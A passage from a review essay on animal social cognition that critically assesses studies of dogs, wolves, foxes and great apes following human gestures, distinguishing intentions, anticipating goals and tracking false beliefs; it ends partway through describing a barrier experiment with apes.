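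At eight weeks, when a person pointed with a finger about 30 cm from the bowl, the wolves chose correctly 66% of the time and the dogs 61%. The researchers could not test four of the 13 wolf pups, even after a second attempt a week later. Wolf pups struggled more than dog pups, bit the handler more often and took longer to look at the experimenter. At four months, with the finger more than 50 cm away, seven pet dogs did better than chance and seven wolves did not, though the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. As adults, eight wolves did as well as eight pet dogs at the same task, even though the wolves had not been trained for it. Control trials without pointing ruled out smell as an explanation.

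The adult wolves still struggled more than the dogs and took longer to make eye contact, but much less so than the pups. Wolves that looked at the experimenter sooner were more successful. The correlation was 0.86, but it comes from only seven animals, so one or two of them could account for much of it. The dogs showed no such correlation, perhaps because nearly all of them looked quickly.

Gácsi and colleagues conclude that animals can acquire the skill in more than one way. Dogs are born ready to look at people and to control themselves around food, which lets them learn early. Wolves can learn the skill through years of experience with people. They call this the "synergistic" hypothesis, because evolved readiness and individual learning reinforce each other. The hypothesis fits the results of Salomons' team well, since all the wolves in that study were under five months old.

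Earlier, Udell and colleagues had also reported grown wolves that outperformed dogs at following pointing gestures. Gácsi and colleagues object that those wolves had received clicker training, in which a sound marks each correct response, and that the pointing arm was still in view when they chose. These objections matter more to whether wolves follow pointing spontaneously than to whether they can learn to.

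In *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, Michelle Lampe and colleagues compared 12 wolves, 14 dogs that lived in packs under the same conditions as the wolves, and 12 pet dogs. All three groups did about equally well when a person signalled where the food was. The wolves were better at using physical clues, such as the rattle of a container with food in it. The pet dogs had more experience of family life but showed no advantage over the pack dogs. This counts against the idea that more contact with people always helps, although the pack dogs may already have had enough.

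Based on this, Juliane Bräuer, one of the researchers, suggested that wolves' ability to understand people after being around them may have made domestication possible, according to MRCVSonline's *Dogs and wolves able to understand human cues*. This reverses the domestication hypothesis, in which domestication produced the skill, and is close to the idea that dogs inherited the skill from wolves. But Boada and Wirobski point out that dogs probably descend from a wolf population that is now extinct, so the ancestors of dogs may not have had a skill found in modern wolves.

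It is also hard to give wolves and dogs an equal upbringing. According to the research that Boada and Wirobski review, dog pups can bond with people if they meet them before seven or eight weeks of age, while wolf pups need intensive hand-rearing from two or three weeks. Wolves without this contact strongly avoid strangers by six weeks. The same schedule of human contact can therefore be enough for a dog but too late for a wolf. Domestication probably produced this difference, which would mean that genes influence part of what Udell and colleagues call the first stage.

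### The foxes

Wolves and dogs differ in many ways besides friendliness, but an experiment in Siberia comes closer to isolating that trait. Researchers there, led at first by the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, spent 45 years breeding foxes that approached people without fear or aggression. They also kept a second population that they did not select for this. They did not breed or test either group for its response to gestures.

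Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes four experiments with young foxes that Hare and colleagues published in 2005. One compared 11 selected foxes with 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old. Each animal had several play sessions with the experimenter, then 18 trials in which the experimenter looked at and pointed to whichever of two bowls held food. The foxes found the food as often as the puppies did. Without a gesture, the foxes could not find it reliably, and they did not improve over the trials. When the team gave the same test to selected and control foxes, both groups did better than chance, but the selected foxes did better.

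The other two experiments used toys. In one, with 17 foxes from each population, the experimenter touched one of two identical toys so that it moved and made a noise. The selected foxes then tended to play with that toy, and the control foxes did not. In the other, an object seemed to move the toy, and the difference disappeared. The control foxes were more interested in a toy that an object had moved than in one that a person had touched.

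This last result suggests that the control foxes could follow a cue but were put off by the human hand. Selection for tameness seems to have changed how the foxes react to people, without necessarily giving them a new ability to understand gestures. The control foxes' above-chance scores in the bowl test also support this interpretation.

In 2020, Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues traced the Siberian foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of the traits that made the experiment famous, such as spotted coats, were already present there. The experiment therefore did not start with wild foxes, and it is weaker evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces the whole set of changes seen in domestic animals.

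The criticism matters less for the gesture results, because the selected and control foxes shared this history. But the controls were not wild foxes either, and generations on farms might partly explain why they could use a point at all. The experiment also had only one selected population and one control population. Two closed populations can drift apart by chance over 45 years, and testing more foxes from each would not reveal whether that had happened. So the experiment shows that a population can become better at using human gestures without being selected for that ability. It makes friendliness a likely cause, but doesn't prove it, because it compared only one pair of populations.

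### Inherited differences among puppies

If evolution shaped the skill, genes should affect it. Emily Bray and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 375 eight-week-old puppies of known pedigree. The puppies followed points and markers above chance from the first trial and did not improve with practice. Genetic differences accounted for more than 40% of the variation both in how well they followed a point and in how long they looked at a person talking to them.

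Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs’ heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, accept that these behaviours are heritable but question what the tests measured. The experimenter kept her finger near the correct cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to whatever had its attention. The puppies always did the pointing test after the marker test, when they may have been tired, so success at pointing might depend partly on how long a puppy can concentrate. This could explain why heritability was lower for the marker test, at below 20%, even though the two tests were very similar. In the looking test, the person was the only interesting thing in the enclosure, with no moving object or toy for comparison.

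Cimarelli and Range also doubt that the puppies had little chance to learn. The puppies were being raised as assistance dogs, and they had been handled by breeders from their fifth day and had daily contact with people. By eight weeks, a puppy has had time to learn that interesting things happen near human hands.

Heritability is the share of the variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Bray's result therefore shows that breeders would have genetic variation to select from if they bred for point-following today. But a heritability figure doesn't show whether individuals have to learn the behaviour, since puppies could inherit different levels of curiosity about people and then learn at different speeds. It doesn't measure the difference between dogs and wolves either. If selection had made a skill identical in every dog, its heritability would be zero because there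 would be no variation left.

In 2017, vonHoldt and colleagues proposed that dogs have an exaggerated tendency to seek social contact, and linked it to variants in genes associated with Williams-Beuren syndrome, a condition that makes people unusually sociable. Boada and Wirobski think that comparisons with wolves so far mostly support the view that dogs are more sociable. They also mention that dogs may instead be more deferential, approaching people because they are inclined to submit to them, while wolves choose to stay away. A deferential animal would also watch people closely, though not mainly out of affection.

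### Dogs without people, and apes with them

The domestication hypothesis is harder to reconcile with results from dogs raised differently from pets. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, cite several studies in which shelter dogs and laboratory dogs bred in kennels did poorly at the object-choice task. They conclude that the skill is not an innate adaptation.

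That goes too far, because an animal can have an evolved readiness to learn something and still need normal experience to develop it, much as a child needs to hear speech in order to talk. Shelter dogs may also be frightened or distracted, and some may be in a shelter because they got on badly with people. The results do rule out the strong prediction that experience makes no difference. They fit the two-stage hypothesis better, although we can't tell from them which stage the dogs missed.

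Clark and colleagues mainly question the comparison between dogs and apes. In a 2002 study, nine of 11 dogs but only two of 11 chimpanzees used a person's gesture to find food, and many later papers treated such gaps as differences between species. Clark and colleagues reviewed nearly two decades of these experiments, covering 2,534 dogs and nonhuman primates, and found that researchers had tested the two groups in systematically different ways.

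The most obvious difference is in upbringing. Most of the dogs were pets, while many of the apes had grown up in institutions with little humanlike interaction. A 1994 study by Call and Tomasello compared an orangutan that people had raised in a humanlike environment with one that had grown up in an institution, and found a marked difference in how well the two understood pointing. Leavens, Kim Bard and colleagues have since argued that comparing a family dog with an institutional ape compares their life experiences rather than their species. Heidi Lyn and colleagues also found large differences between apes from different backgrounds.

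Apes, unlike dogs, usually take the test from inside a cage, for the experimenter's safety. When Udell's team put a fence between dogs and an experimenter who tapped the right container, the dogs' success fell by 31%. Kirchhofer and colleagues, whose comparison of dogs and chimpanzees favoured the dogs, also found that dogs did worse behind a barrier. Experimenters also often place containers about 40 cm apart for apes and about 2 m apart for dogs. With the containers close together and straight ahead, an ape may stare at them and miss the gesture.

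Clark and colleagues report that the species differences disappear when animals have similar histories and take similar tests. The usual gap between apes and dogs is therefore poor evidence that domestication produced the skill, although the two may still not be equally skilled, since few studies match them on everything at once. Even with human care in early life, MacLean and Hare's sanctuary apes fell to chance when the hand was further from the food.

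Supporters of the domestication hypothesis reply that the comparison with wolves doesn't have this flaw. In Salomons' study, the difference in rearing favoured the wolves, and the dogs still did better. This is a good reply for young animals. But it doesn't fix the comparison with apes, and the adult wolves in Gácsi's and Lampe's studies remain a problem for the view that only domesticated animals can become good at following points.

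### A special mechanism, or learning and attention

Together, the wolf studies make it unlikely that following a simple point requires a mechanism that evolved during domestication, since wolves were never domesticated and some follow points as well as pet dogs do. In *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018), Lea and Osthaus compared dogs with other carnivores, other social hunters and other domestic animals, and found dogs' social skills unexceptional in every comparison. Pigs and goats also follow points well, as do sea lions and dolphins, which have no history of domestication, although some of these sea mammals had extensive training.

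Domestication still seems to have made the skill easier to develop. Dogs acquire it earlier than wolves and with less human contact. The most consistent difference between the two is how they behave towards people before any gesture. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* (2024) notes that dogs look at people more than wolves of the same age do, whether the wolves had the same upbringing or much more human contact. When the animals face a problem they can't solve, wolves' persistence may explain part of this difference, because a wolf still working at a box has no reason to look up. But dogs also look sooner when someone is about to point.

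An animal that watches people calmly from a few weeks of age will see thousands of hands move towards food before anyone tests it, so general learning could account for much of its skill with human gestures. The evidence doesn't rule out a more specialised mechanism in dogs, and Gácsi and colleagues suspect that dogs keep an advantage over adult wolves with harder gestures, such as a point across the body. Wolves may also inherit an ability to read other wolves, in which case general learning alone would not explain their success with people.

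An experiment on upbringing might separate these possibilities. Friendly people could raise puppies from birth without pointing or putting food down by hand, so that the puppies accepted humans but had no chance to learn what hands predict. If the puppies followed a point on the first trial, but did not follow a moving object that attracted just as much attention, the case for a special mechanism would be much stronger. If they had to learn to follow a point, the two-stage hypothesis would hold for dogs as well as wolves.

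## Telling what a person meant to do from what happened

An animal can follow a pointing hand without considering what the person wants, because the gesture and the person's purpose lead to the same cup. When an action fails, the result differs from what the person intended. In the unwilling–unable test, the animal gets no food whether the person is teasing or clumsy, and only the person's intention differs.

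Before they can talk, human infants react differently to an adult who is unwilling to give them a toy than to one who is trying but unable to. Tanya Behne and colleagues found that from nine months, infants reached for the toy and looked away more often when an adult teased them with it than when she tried to hand it over but dropped it.

### Apes, monkeys, horses and parrots

Call and colleagues tested 12 chimpanzees in a zoo. An experimenter regularly passed them fruit through a hole in a transparent panel. Occasionally, the experimenter instead teasingly pulled the fruit back, clumsily dropped it, or tried to push it through a hole that was too small.

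Call and colleagues write in their summary that the chimpanzees did more and left earlier when the experimenter was unwilling than when the experimenter was unable. But the account by Völter and colleagues shows that neither measure separated teasing from both kinds of failure. The chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the experimenter teased them than when the hole was blocked, but not significantly more often than when the experimenter dropped the fruit. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly sooner than when the hole was blocked.

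With only 12 animals, the missing differences may have been too small to detect. But the pattern also fits apes that track whether someone could hand over the fruit and whether it is likely to arrive. Begging may be worth the effort with both a teaser and a clumsy person, because either could hand over the fruit. Waiting is less worthwhile with a teaser or a blocked hole, because the fruit's arrival is doubtful. These apes would need to tell a teasing hand from a fumbling one, but not to sort people into willing and unwilling.

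Other researchers have since run the test with several species.

| Animals | Number | Conditions they saw | Reactions differed between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 12 | teasing, clumsy, blocked | teasing and blocked (begging); teasing and clumsy (leaving) |
| Capuchin monkeys | 6 | teasing, clumsy, blocked | teasing and clumsy |
| Horses | 21 | teasing, clumsy, blocked | teasing and clumsy |
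| Tonkean macaques | 15 | teasing, blocked | teasing and blocked |
| African grey parrots | 3 | teasing, blocked | teasing and blocked |

The results for macaques and parrots are the hardest to interpret because these animals never saw the clumsy condition. A human onlooker can easily see that a person facing a blocked opening means well, but the block also changes the scene physically and puts the food out of reach, and an animal could respond to that without considering the person. Horses left sooner when something blocked the food than when the experimenter dropped it, although the experimenter was equally willing both times. Comparing teasing with clumsiness is therefore more useful, and 39 animals from the species discussed here have been tested on both.

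### Dogs with a teasing person and a clumsy one

In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) tested 51 pet dogs. In each condition, an experimenter offered the dog up to five pieces of food, one at a time, at a gap between two transparent walls. Every piece ended up on the floor on her side. In one condition she pulled it away and put it there, in another she dropped it, and in the third she found the gap closed and put it down. The dogs could walk around the walls to get the food. The researchers reasoned that dogs should hesitate to take food that a person is deliberately keeping from them, but can go straight to food that she meant them to have.

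Each dog had one teasing trial, one clumsy trial and one blocked trial. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time came from the teasing trial, 32% from the clumsy one and 25% from the blocked one. If the conditions had made no difference, each share would have been about a third. Dogs sat or lay down 17 times, 11 of them during teasing, and stopped moving their tails 18 times, 14 of them during teasing.

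These results have simpler explanations. At home, a dog can often eat what falls on the floor, so dropped food may have drawn the dogs around the wall whatever they thought of the experimenter. The experimenter in this study also said "ha-ha!" or "oops!", and the dogs may have reacted to her tone. Schünemann and colleagues rightly reply that her hand moved in almost the same way in the teasing and blocked conditions, so movement alone cannot explain why dogs waited longer when she teased them. But closing the gap was itself a reason to walk around. Twelve dogs did so as soon as an assistant pushed the walls together, before the experimenter offered any food, and the team then had them practice going around the partition again.

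In Vienna, Völter and colleagues removed the exclamations and kept the dropped food out of reach. In their first experiment, 48 dogs had four trials in each condition. The dogs spent more time away from the panel, looked away more often and visited their owners more when the experimenter teased them than when she dropped the food. Body-tracking software using eight camera angles also showed that the dogs wandered over more of the room when teased, so the result does not depend only on people scoring the videos.

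The blocked condition again complicates the interpretation, because dogs stayed away longest and looked away most when a sheet covered the holes, although the experimenter was trying to feed them. They also spent more time at the sides of her enclosure, where food could have fitted through the wire mesh. Sitting or lying down was the only main measure that grouped together the two conditions in which she tried to feed the dogs but failed, and dogs did it more during teasing than during either of them. Völter and colleagues had expected this result, which they interpreted as a sign that the dogs were giving up on the food. But owners often train dogs to sit for a treat, so a dog that sits in front of a teasing person may be asking for the sausage.

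The dogs' tails pointed further to the right when the experimenter was clumsy than when she was teasing. Other studies have linked this to things that dogs want to approach, and Völter and colleagues take it as support for the view that dogs recognised her willingness. If so, we would expect the tails to point further right in the blocked condition too, but they did not. Tail direction seems to have depended on the prospect of getting food at least as much as on the experimenter's willingness to give it.

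A second experiment with 48 new dogs compared only teasing and clumsiness. The owners wore blindfolds, and the experimenter made the two movements more alike by pulling the teasing hand back and down, as if following a dropped slice. The dogs still stayed away longer and sat or lay down more when the experimenter teased them.

Pet dogs can evidently tell teasing from fumbling, even when nobody speaks and the dogs cannot reach the dropped food. Völter and colleagues claim only that dogs act as if they understood the intention. A dog may have learned at home that food often follows a fumble and that a hand pulling food away means the food is forbidden. Behaviour rules like these would produce the same results.

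### Remembering who was willing

A dog that understands that one person was trying to feed it and another was teasing it might treat them differently later. Völter and colleagues tested this in the second experiment by having one woman tease the dogs and another play the clumsy role. Afterwards, both women came out of the enclosure and stood still. Of the 47 dogs that approached either of them, 47% went to the clumsy woman first, and on average the dogs spent equal time near each. The women then knelt and pointed at different bowls, both containing food. Over eight trials, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50%.

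Several things could explain this. Each woman had given the dog two slices of sausage before every test trial to keep it interested, so both had fed it the same amount. A dog that judged people by how much they had fed it would have had no reason to prefer either. Some dogs may also have gone to the teasing woman to appease her while others went to the clumsy one for food, and these choices would cancel out in the average. In the pointing trials, a dog found food in whichever bowl it chose, so it never learned that one woman's advice was worse.

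A dog could also understand an intention without drawing any conclusion about the person's character. Schünemann and colleagues distinguish an intention-in-action, which guides what someone is doing now, from a prior intention, which is a plan for later. The unwilling–unable test concerns only the first. Someone who is teasing a dog now may be generous five minutes later, as people often are with dogs. The dogs may therefore have recognised the teasing even though they did not avoid the teaser or ignore her advice.

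Studies of how dogs judge people in other situations have had mixed results. *Do dogs form reputations of humans?* cites an experiment by Carballo and colleagues in which dogs came to prefer a generous person to a selfish one after repeated dealings with both. But the generous person had fed them, so they could have learned this preference without considering intentions. The newer study tested forty pet dogs, which watched one person feed another dog while a second person withheld food, or dealt with two such people directly. The dogs did not reliably prefer the generous person in either case.

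An observer who knows whether a failure came from the person or the object can better choose how to help. Gweon and Schulz showed that 16-month-old infants can use this distinction. The infants watched two adults try to make a toy play a sound, then failed to make it work themselves. They tended to hand the toy to a parent if one adult had always succeeded and the other had always failed, but to reach for a different toy if both adults had succeeded equally often.

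Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, adapted this for dogs using two pet gates, with the dog's owner sitting behind them. In one experiment, one person opened both gates with a "Yay!" and another rattled both and failed with an "Aww". In the other, both people could open one gate but not the other. One person then stood at each gate, and the owner called the dog. Twenty dogs took part in each experiment, with two trials each. The dogs did not choose the competent person or the working gate more often than chance. The main analysis favoured no preference over a preference by about 3.5 to 1 for the people and 5 to 1 for the gates.

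These dogs had to keep track of two people who took turns at two gates and then moved again, and a dog whose owner is calling may simply run towards the owner. Bastos and colleagues accept that this may have hidden an ability the dogs have. They also cite a study by Chijiiwa and colleagues in which female dogs approached a person who could open a jar of food more than one who could not. However, the opened jar may have drawn the dogs to that side, and several studies of how dogs evaluate people controlled for this kind of attraction and found no preference.

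In a much simpler experiment, Riedel and colleagues (2006) found that dogs used a marker on a container to find food just as readily when a person had put it there by accident as when the person had placed it deliberately. A person who drops a marker by accident isn't trying to show where the food is, so dogs that follow it will make the same mistake whenever a person's accident looks like a signal.

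### Expecting a person to want the same object

Woodward's looking test separates a person's goal from their movement without using a failed action. Once the observer is used to seeing a person go to one of two objects, the experimenter swaps the objects.

Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014), in *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?*, tested dogs with a globe and a watering can. Nineteen dogs watched a woman walk in, crouch and touch one of the objects until they lost interest. Another 21 watched a black box, pushed by a person behind a curtain, bump into one of the objects. The two objects then swapped places. Dogs in the first group looked for an average of 6.5 seconds when the woman touched the other object and 3.9 seconds when she touched the old object in its new place. Dogs in the second group looked for 4.1 seconds when the box bumped into the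 other object and 5.6 seconds when it bumped into the old one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

These averages come from three trials of each kind. On the first trials alone, the dogs looked at the woman for 6.9 and 5.9 seconds, a difference that was not significant. Surprise should be greatest the first time something unexpected happens, so this weakens the case that the dogs had predicted her choice. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues argue that both kinds of event are new on the first trial and so hold a dog's attention. They also consider whether the dogs expected the woman to do something interesting for them with the new object, such as play with it or take food from it. Few dogs went to look at either object when released, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

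Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call tested great apes by recording where they looked before an action was complete. The apes watched a video in which a hand grasped the same one of two toys three times. The toys then switched places, and the hand moved to a point between them and stopped. The apes tended to look ahead to the toy the hand had grasped before, in its new place. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, they instead looked to that toy's old place, where the other toy now was. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy and the claw to return to the same place.

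Lucrezia Lonardo and colleagues (2024) tested whether dogs expect someone to pursue an object or return to a place by showing the same videos to 13 dogs trained to keep their heads on a chinrest. The dogs' first looks favoured neither the old toy nor the old place, whether the video showed the hand or the claw. They mostly looked at whichever toy was higher on the screen. In over 40% of trials, they did not look ahead to either toy.

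In a second experiment, the team showed 19 dogs slower videos in which a whole person kicked one of two toys, or a self-propelled box bumped into it. When the person paused between the swapped toys, three dogs looked first at the old toy and eight at the old place, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dogs' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, widened more when the person or box took a new path to the old toy than when it took the old path to a new toy. On this measure, the dogs expected the person to go back to the same place, the opposite of what Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found.

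Differences between the two studies could explain this. Marshall-Pescini's dogs watched a live person and needed a median of nine repetitions to lose interest, while Lonardo's dogs saw three repetitions on a screen. A preference for places also fits other evidence about dogs. Tauzin's group found that dogs tend to take a point as indicating a place rather than an object. When dogs copy a demonstration, they are also more likely to go to the same spot than to use the same object. If a person's favourite mug had moved to another shelf, a dog with this bias would wrongly expect her to reach for the old shelf every time.

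Humans may not be a clear standard of comparison. Woodward's group found that infants look ahead to the object a hand has been grasping. But when Ganglmayer and colleagues repeated the test in several laboratories in 2019, infants anticipated the path rather than the object. If human infants do this too, it is not evidence of something peculiar to dogs' minds.

### Understanding an action one cannot perform

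One explanation is that we recognise goals using the same processes that control our own movements. On this view, an observer sees a reach as aimed at a cup because it could make the same reach itself. A strict version would mean that an animal without hands cannot understand grasping, and a system without a body cannot understand any bodily action in this way.

Some evidence supports the idea. Eight-month-old infants trained in reaching predicted the target of someone else's reach better than untrained infants. Rhesus macaques interpreted a person's actions as directed at a goal only when the actions were familiar. The apes in Kano and Call's study could grasp things themselves, while the dogs that failed to look ahead in the same test could not.

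Infants and macaques usually become familiar with an action by both watching it and doing it, so it is difficult to tell which matters. Lonardo's team chose dogs because an adult pet dog has watched human hands for years without ever having any. The dogs' results match what the strict version predicts. But the dogs hardly looked ahead, even while the hand was on its way to a toy, so they may not use their eyes in this way. Dogs have sharper vision towards the edges of their visual field than primates do, and may not need to look directly at a target as much. The results for the box also fit the strict version poorly. Lonardo and colleagues point out that dogs may know from experience what it is to bump into things, but the dogs were no better at predicting which toy the box would go to.

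Other evidence counts against the strict version. Infants attribute goals to self-propelled boxes and to actions they can't perform, if the agent behaves in certain ways, such as taking different routes to the same target or moving efficiently. Horses have no hands, yet they react differently to someone who teases them with food and someone who drops it, as did the dogs in both of Völter's experiments. In an earlier study by Lonardo's team, dogs looked at the target of an action sooner when a human performed it than when another dog did. We would expect the reverse if dogs relied on their own movements to interpret what they saw, although they may have found the other dog too interesting to look away from.

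Dogs can also relate some human actions to their own bodies. One dog trained to copy people watched a person mime a jump where there was no hurdle, then jumped over a real hurdle some distance away. The person had shown only the movement, so the dog had to supply the obstacle that gave the jump a purpose. The evidence is less secure from an experiment in which a dog was the demonstrator. When it pulled a rod with its paw while holding a ball in its mouth, observing dogs used their mouths, as if they understood that the paw was a substitute. When its mouth was empty, they used their paws. Kaminski and colleagues later argued that the ball had distracted the dogs from what the paw was doing.

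How strongly these results count against the own-action requirement depends on what success in each test involves. If horses and dogs have only learned which hand movements come before food, their success shows that an animal can respond usefully to human intentions without being able to perform the action, but it reveals little about whether they understand goals. The infant studies with boxes are better evidence on whether the observer understands goals, because a box makes no movements for an infant to match with its own. Prétôt, Weiss and Brosnan (2018), in *Do nonhuman primates ascribe goals to the choices of conspecifics?*, consider it a limitation of primate research that the animals often have to interpret a human instead of their own species. That difference between species is useful for testing the own-action requirement, because the less an observer's body resembles the actor's,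 the less its success can depend on having made the same movement.

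## Tracking what a person knows or believes

Knowing what people want helps to predict what they will do, but people also act on what they think is true. A woman who wants her sandwich will go to the fridge if she thinks it is there, even if her flatmate has eaten it. An observer cannot see what she thinks, only that she put the sandwich in the fridge and was out of the room when her flatmate took it.

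Daniel Povinelli and colleagues have argued that animals could pass almost every test of whether they understand knowledge and belief without understanding either. One animal might work out from what it sees that a person has a certain belief, and use that belief to predict what the person will do. Another could pass the same test by using a behaviour rule that links the same sights directly to what usually happens next.

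Both explanations fit an experiment with chimpanzees. Hare, Call and Tomasello let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food behind a barrier, where only it could see the food. It may have realised that the dominant could not see this food and so would not come for it. Alternatively, as Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is dogs' tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans' auditory perspective?*, it may have learned that a dominant usually gets any food that it is facing in daylight, with its eyes open and nothing in the way. It would then have reason to choose the food behind the barrier, even with no idea of what seeing is.

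Low-ranking chimpanzees also prefer food that the dominant did not see being hidden. A behaviour rule that explains this has to be longer, such as that dominants go for food they were facing when someone put it down. The objection shows only that we cannot tell from these experiments whether chimpanzees follow such rules. It also applies to infants who can't yet talk. In 2005, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman argued that infants could pass a test of belief by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

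### Predicting where a mistaken person will look

Researchers focus on false beliefs because when a person's beliefs are true, an observer can predict her actions from the facts alone. In the best-known test for children, a doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Children then say where Sally will look for it. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) distinguishes this classic test from tests in which participants respond with an action, such as helping to open a box, and from "implicit" tests that only record where participants look. Children usually pass the classic test at four or five. Infants of one or two have passed the other kinds, although several laboratories have struggled to replicate some of those results.

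Apes failed false-belief tests for many years. Then Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a version of an anticipatory-looking test for two-year-olds. To hold the apes' attention, the researchers filmed a quarrel between a man and a costumed ape they called King Kong. In one film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks and the man went after him. In another, King Kong stole the man's stone and hid it in one of two boxes.

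The apes first saw two scenes in which the man watched King Kong hide and then searched the correct place, once on the left and once on the right. In the test scene, he saw King Kong hide in one haystack and then left through a door. While he was away, King Kong moved to the other haystack and then ran off. The man came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks for 4.5 seconds, and the film stopped before he reached either one.

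Because King Kong had gone, apes had no reason to look at either haystack unless they were considering what the man would do. Half the apes saw a different version, in which the man watched King Kong change haystacks and missed only his escape. In that version the man should search the last hiding place, while in the version above he should search the first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would be right in only one version.

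Of the 40 apes that saw the haystack film, 30 looked at a haystack as the man approached. Twenty of them looked first at the one where he wrongly thought King Kong was, though this could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.098). In the box test, 22 of 30 apes looked at a box, and 17 looked first at the one where the man wrongly thought his stone was (p = 0.016). Among the 29 apes that took both tests, the preference was clear overall (p = 0.001) and just significant in each version.

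The apes had no experience of such events before the study, and the films never showed what the man did when he was mistaken, so the apes probably had no rule for this particular scene. But Perner and Ruffman's general rule would explain the apes' results just as well as the infants'. Krupenye and colleagues accept this, but reply that the rule can't easily explain the rest of the evidence that apes understand what others see and know.

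### The green shirt

Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes may not have been predicting the man's behaviour. She calls her explanation submentalizing, in which general processes such as memory and attention produce behaviour that looks like mind reading. In the film with the boxes, the man wore a bright green shirt. An ape might remember that the stone was in the left box when a patch of green was on the screen. When the green came back, it would remind the ape of that scene and draw its eyes to the left box.

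If this is right, a green shape should have the same effect on the apes as a person in green. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) remade the film with a green semicircle instead of the man and a grey triangle instead of King Kong. The apes watched the key events closely, but only 22 of 43 then looked at either box. Fourteen of the 22 looked first at the box that had held the stone when the green shape left, which was not reliably more than half (p = 0.28). The apes didn't spend more time looking at that box either.

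Krupenye and colleagues conclude that memory and attention are not enough to explain the original result. Their first-look data support this only weakly, because the team did not directly compare the control film with the original. In the control, 64% of first looks went to the predicted box, compared with 77% in the original, a difference that chance could easily produce with 22 apes in each group. The 64% is also close to the 67% for the haystack film, which the team counted as evidence that apes track beliefs.

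The other measures are more convincing. Only 51% of apes looked at a box, compared with 73%, and those that did showed no preference in looking time. Kano and Call's earlier finding that apes have different expectations of a hand and a mechanical claw also counts against Heyes's explanation. The apes may not have cared what a semicircle would do next, though, so the control makes submentalizing less likely without ruling it out.

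### Helping someone who is mistaken

In the looking tests, apes only had to watch. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) tested whether apes could use a person's belief to work out how to help him. The apes first learned to unlock boxes by sliding a bolt. In the test, a man put a rattling toy into one of two boxes, and an assistant later moved it to the other box and locked both. The man then tugged at the first box, which was now empty, failed to open it and made a helpless gesture. He pushed both boxes within the ape's reach and looked down.

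If the man was out of the room when the assistant moved the toy, he presumably thinks it is still in the box he is tugging at, so the helpful response is to unlock the other box, where the toy is now. If he saw the assistant move the toy, he must want the empty box for some other reason, and the helpful response is to unlock the empty box. The apes got a grape whichever box they chose, so they could not learn the correct answer from the reward.

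Buttelmann and colleagues tested 34 apes, half in each condition, with six trials per ape. When the man was mistaken, the apes chose the box with the toy 77% of the time. When he knew about the move, they chose it 53% of the time, no different from chance.

The apes might have assumed that anyone who has been away wants to find the object, without considering what that person believes. The team tested this in another experiment with 29 of the same apes. In one condition, the man gave the object to the assistant before he left, so he had no particular belief about where she would put it. The apes then chose each box half the time. When he saw her put the object in a box before he left, and she moved it while he was away, they chose the box with the object 72% of the time.

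These experiments show that apes respond differently to a mistaken person and one who merely doesn't know, but not that apes understand what a well-informed person wants. 18-month-old infants usually help a well-informed man open the empty box, but the apes chose at random, as 16-month-olds did in an earlier study. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that it is hard to see why anyone would open an empty box.

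A behaviour rule can also explain both experiments. An ape might expect that a person tugging at the box where he last saw an object wants that object. This rule gives the correct answer when the man is mistaken and no answer in the other conditions, where the apes guessed. Another possible cue is that the assistant moved the object furtively when the man was mistaken, which could have made its new location more memorable. In the first experiment, the assistant glanced at the door to check that the man was not watching.

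It is still unclear why apes passed this test after failing so many others. In the earlier tests, they had to work out someone's belief to get food for themselves. Buttelmann and colleagues think the prospect of food may have distracted them or made it harder to control their impulses.

### Judging by one's own experience

In 1998, Heyes proposed what is now called the goggles test to address the behaviour-rule objection. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for their colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. Before the test, it never sees anyone else wear them. A person then puts on one of the pairs, and the experimenter records whether the animal behaves as if the person can see.

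The person looks and acts the same in both pairs of goggles except for their colour, so the animal cannot tell from watching her whether she can see. It has also had no chance to learn how people act in goggles of each colour, so it cannot rely on a rule learned by watching others. If it treats her as sighted in one pair and blind in the other, it must be applying to her what it learned from its own experience with the goggles.

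Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tried this with 18-month-old infants. Some infants first wore a trick blindfold they could see through, and others wore a normal one. When an adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards a toy, the infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed her gaze more often.

Karg and colleagues got mixed results with chimpanzees. The chimpanzees followed a person's gaze equally often whether she wore a mask they knew to be see-through or one they knew to be opaque. But when they could steal food from a person, they preferred the food under a lid she couldn't see through.

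Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with the King Kong film. They made two white cloth barriers that looked the same from a distance, but up close an ape could see through only one. Each ape got to know just one barrier, as an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it for about five minutes.

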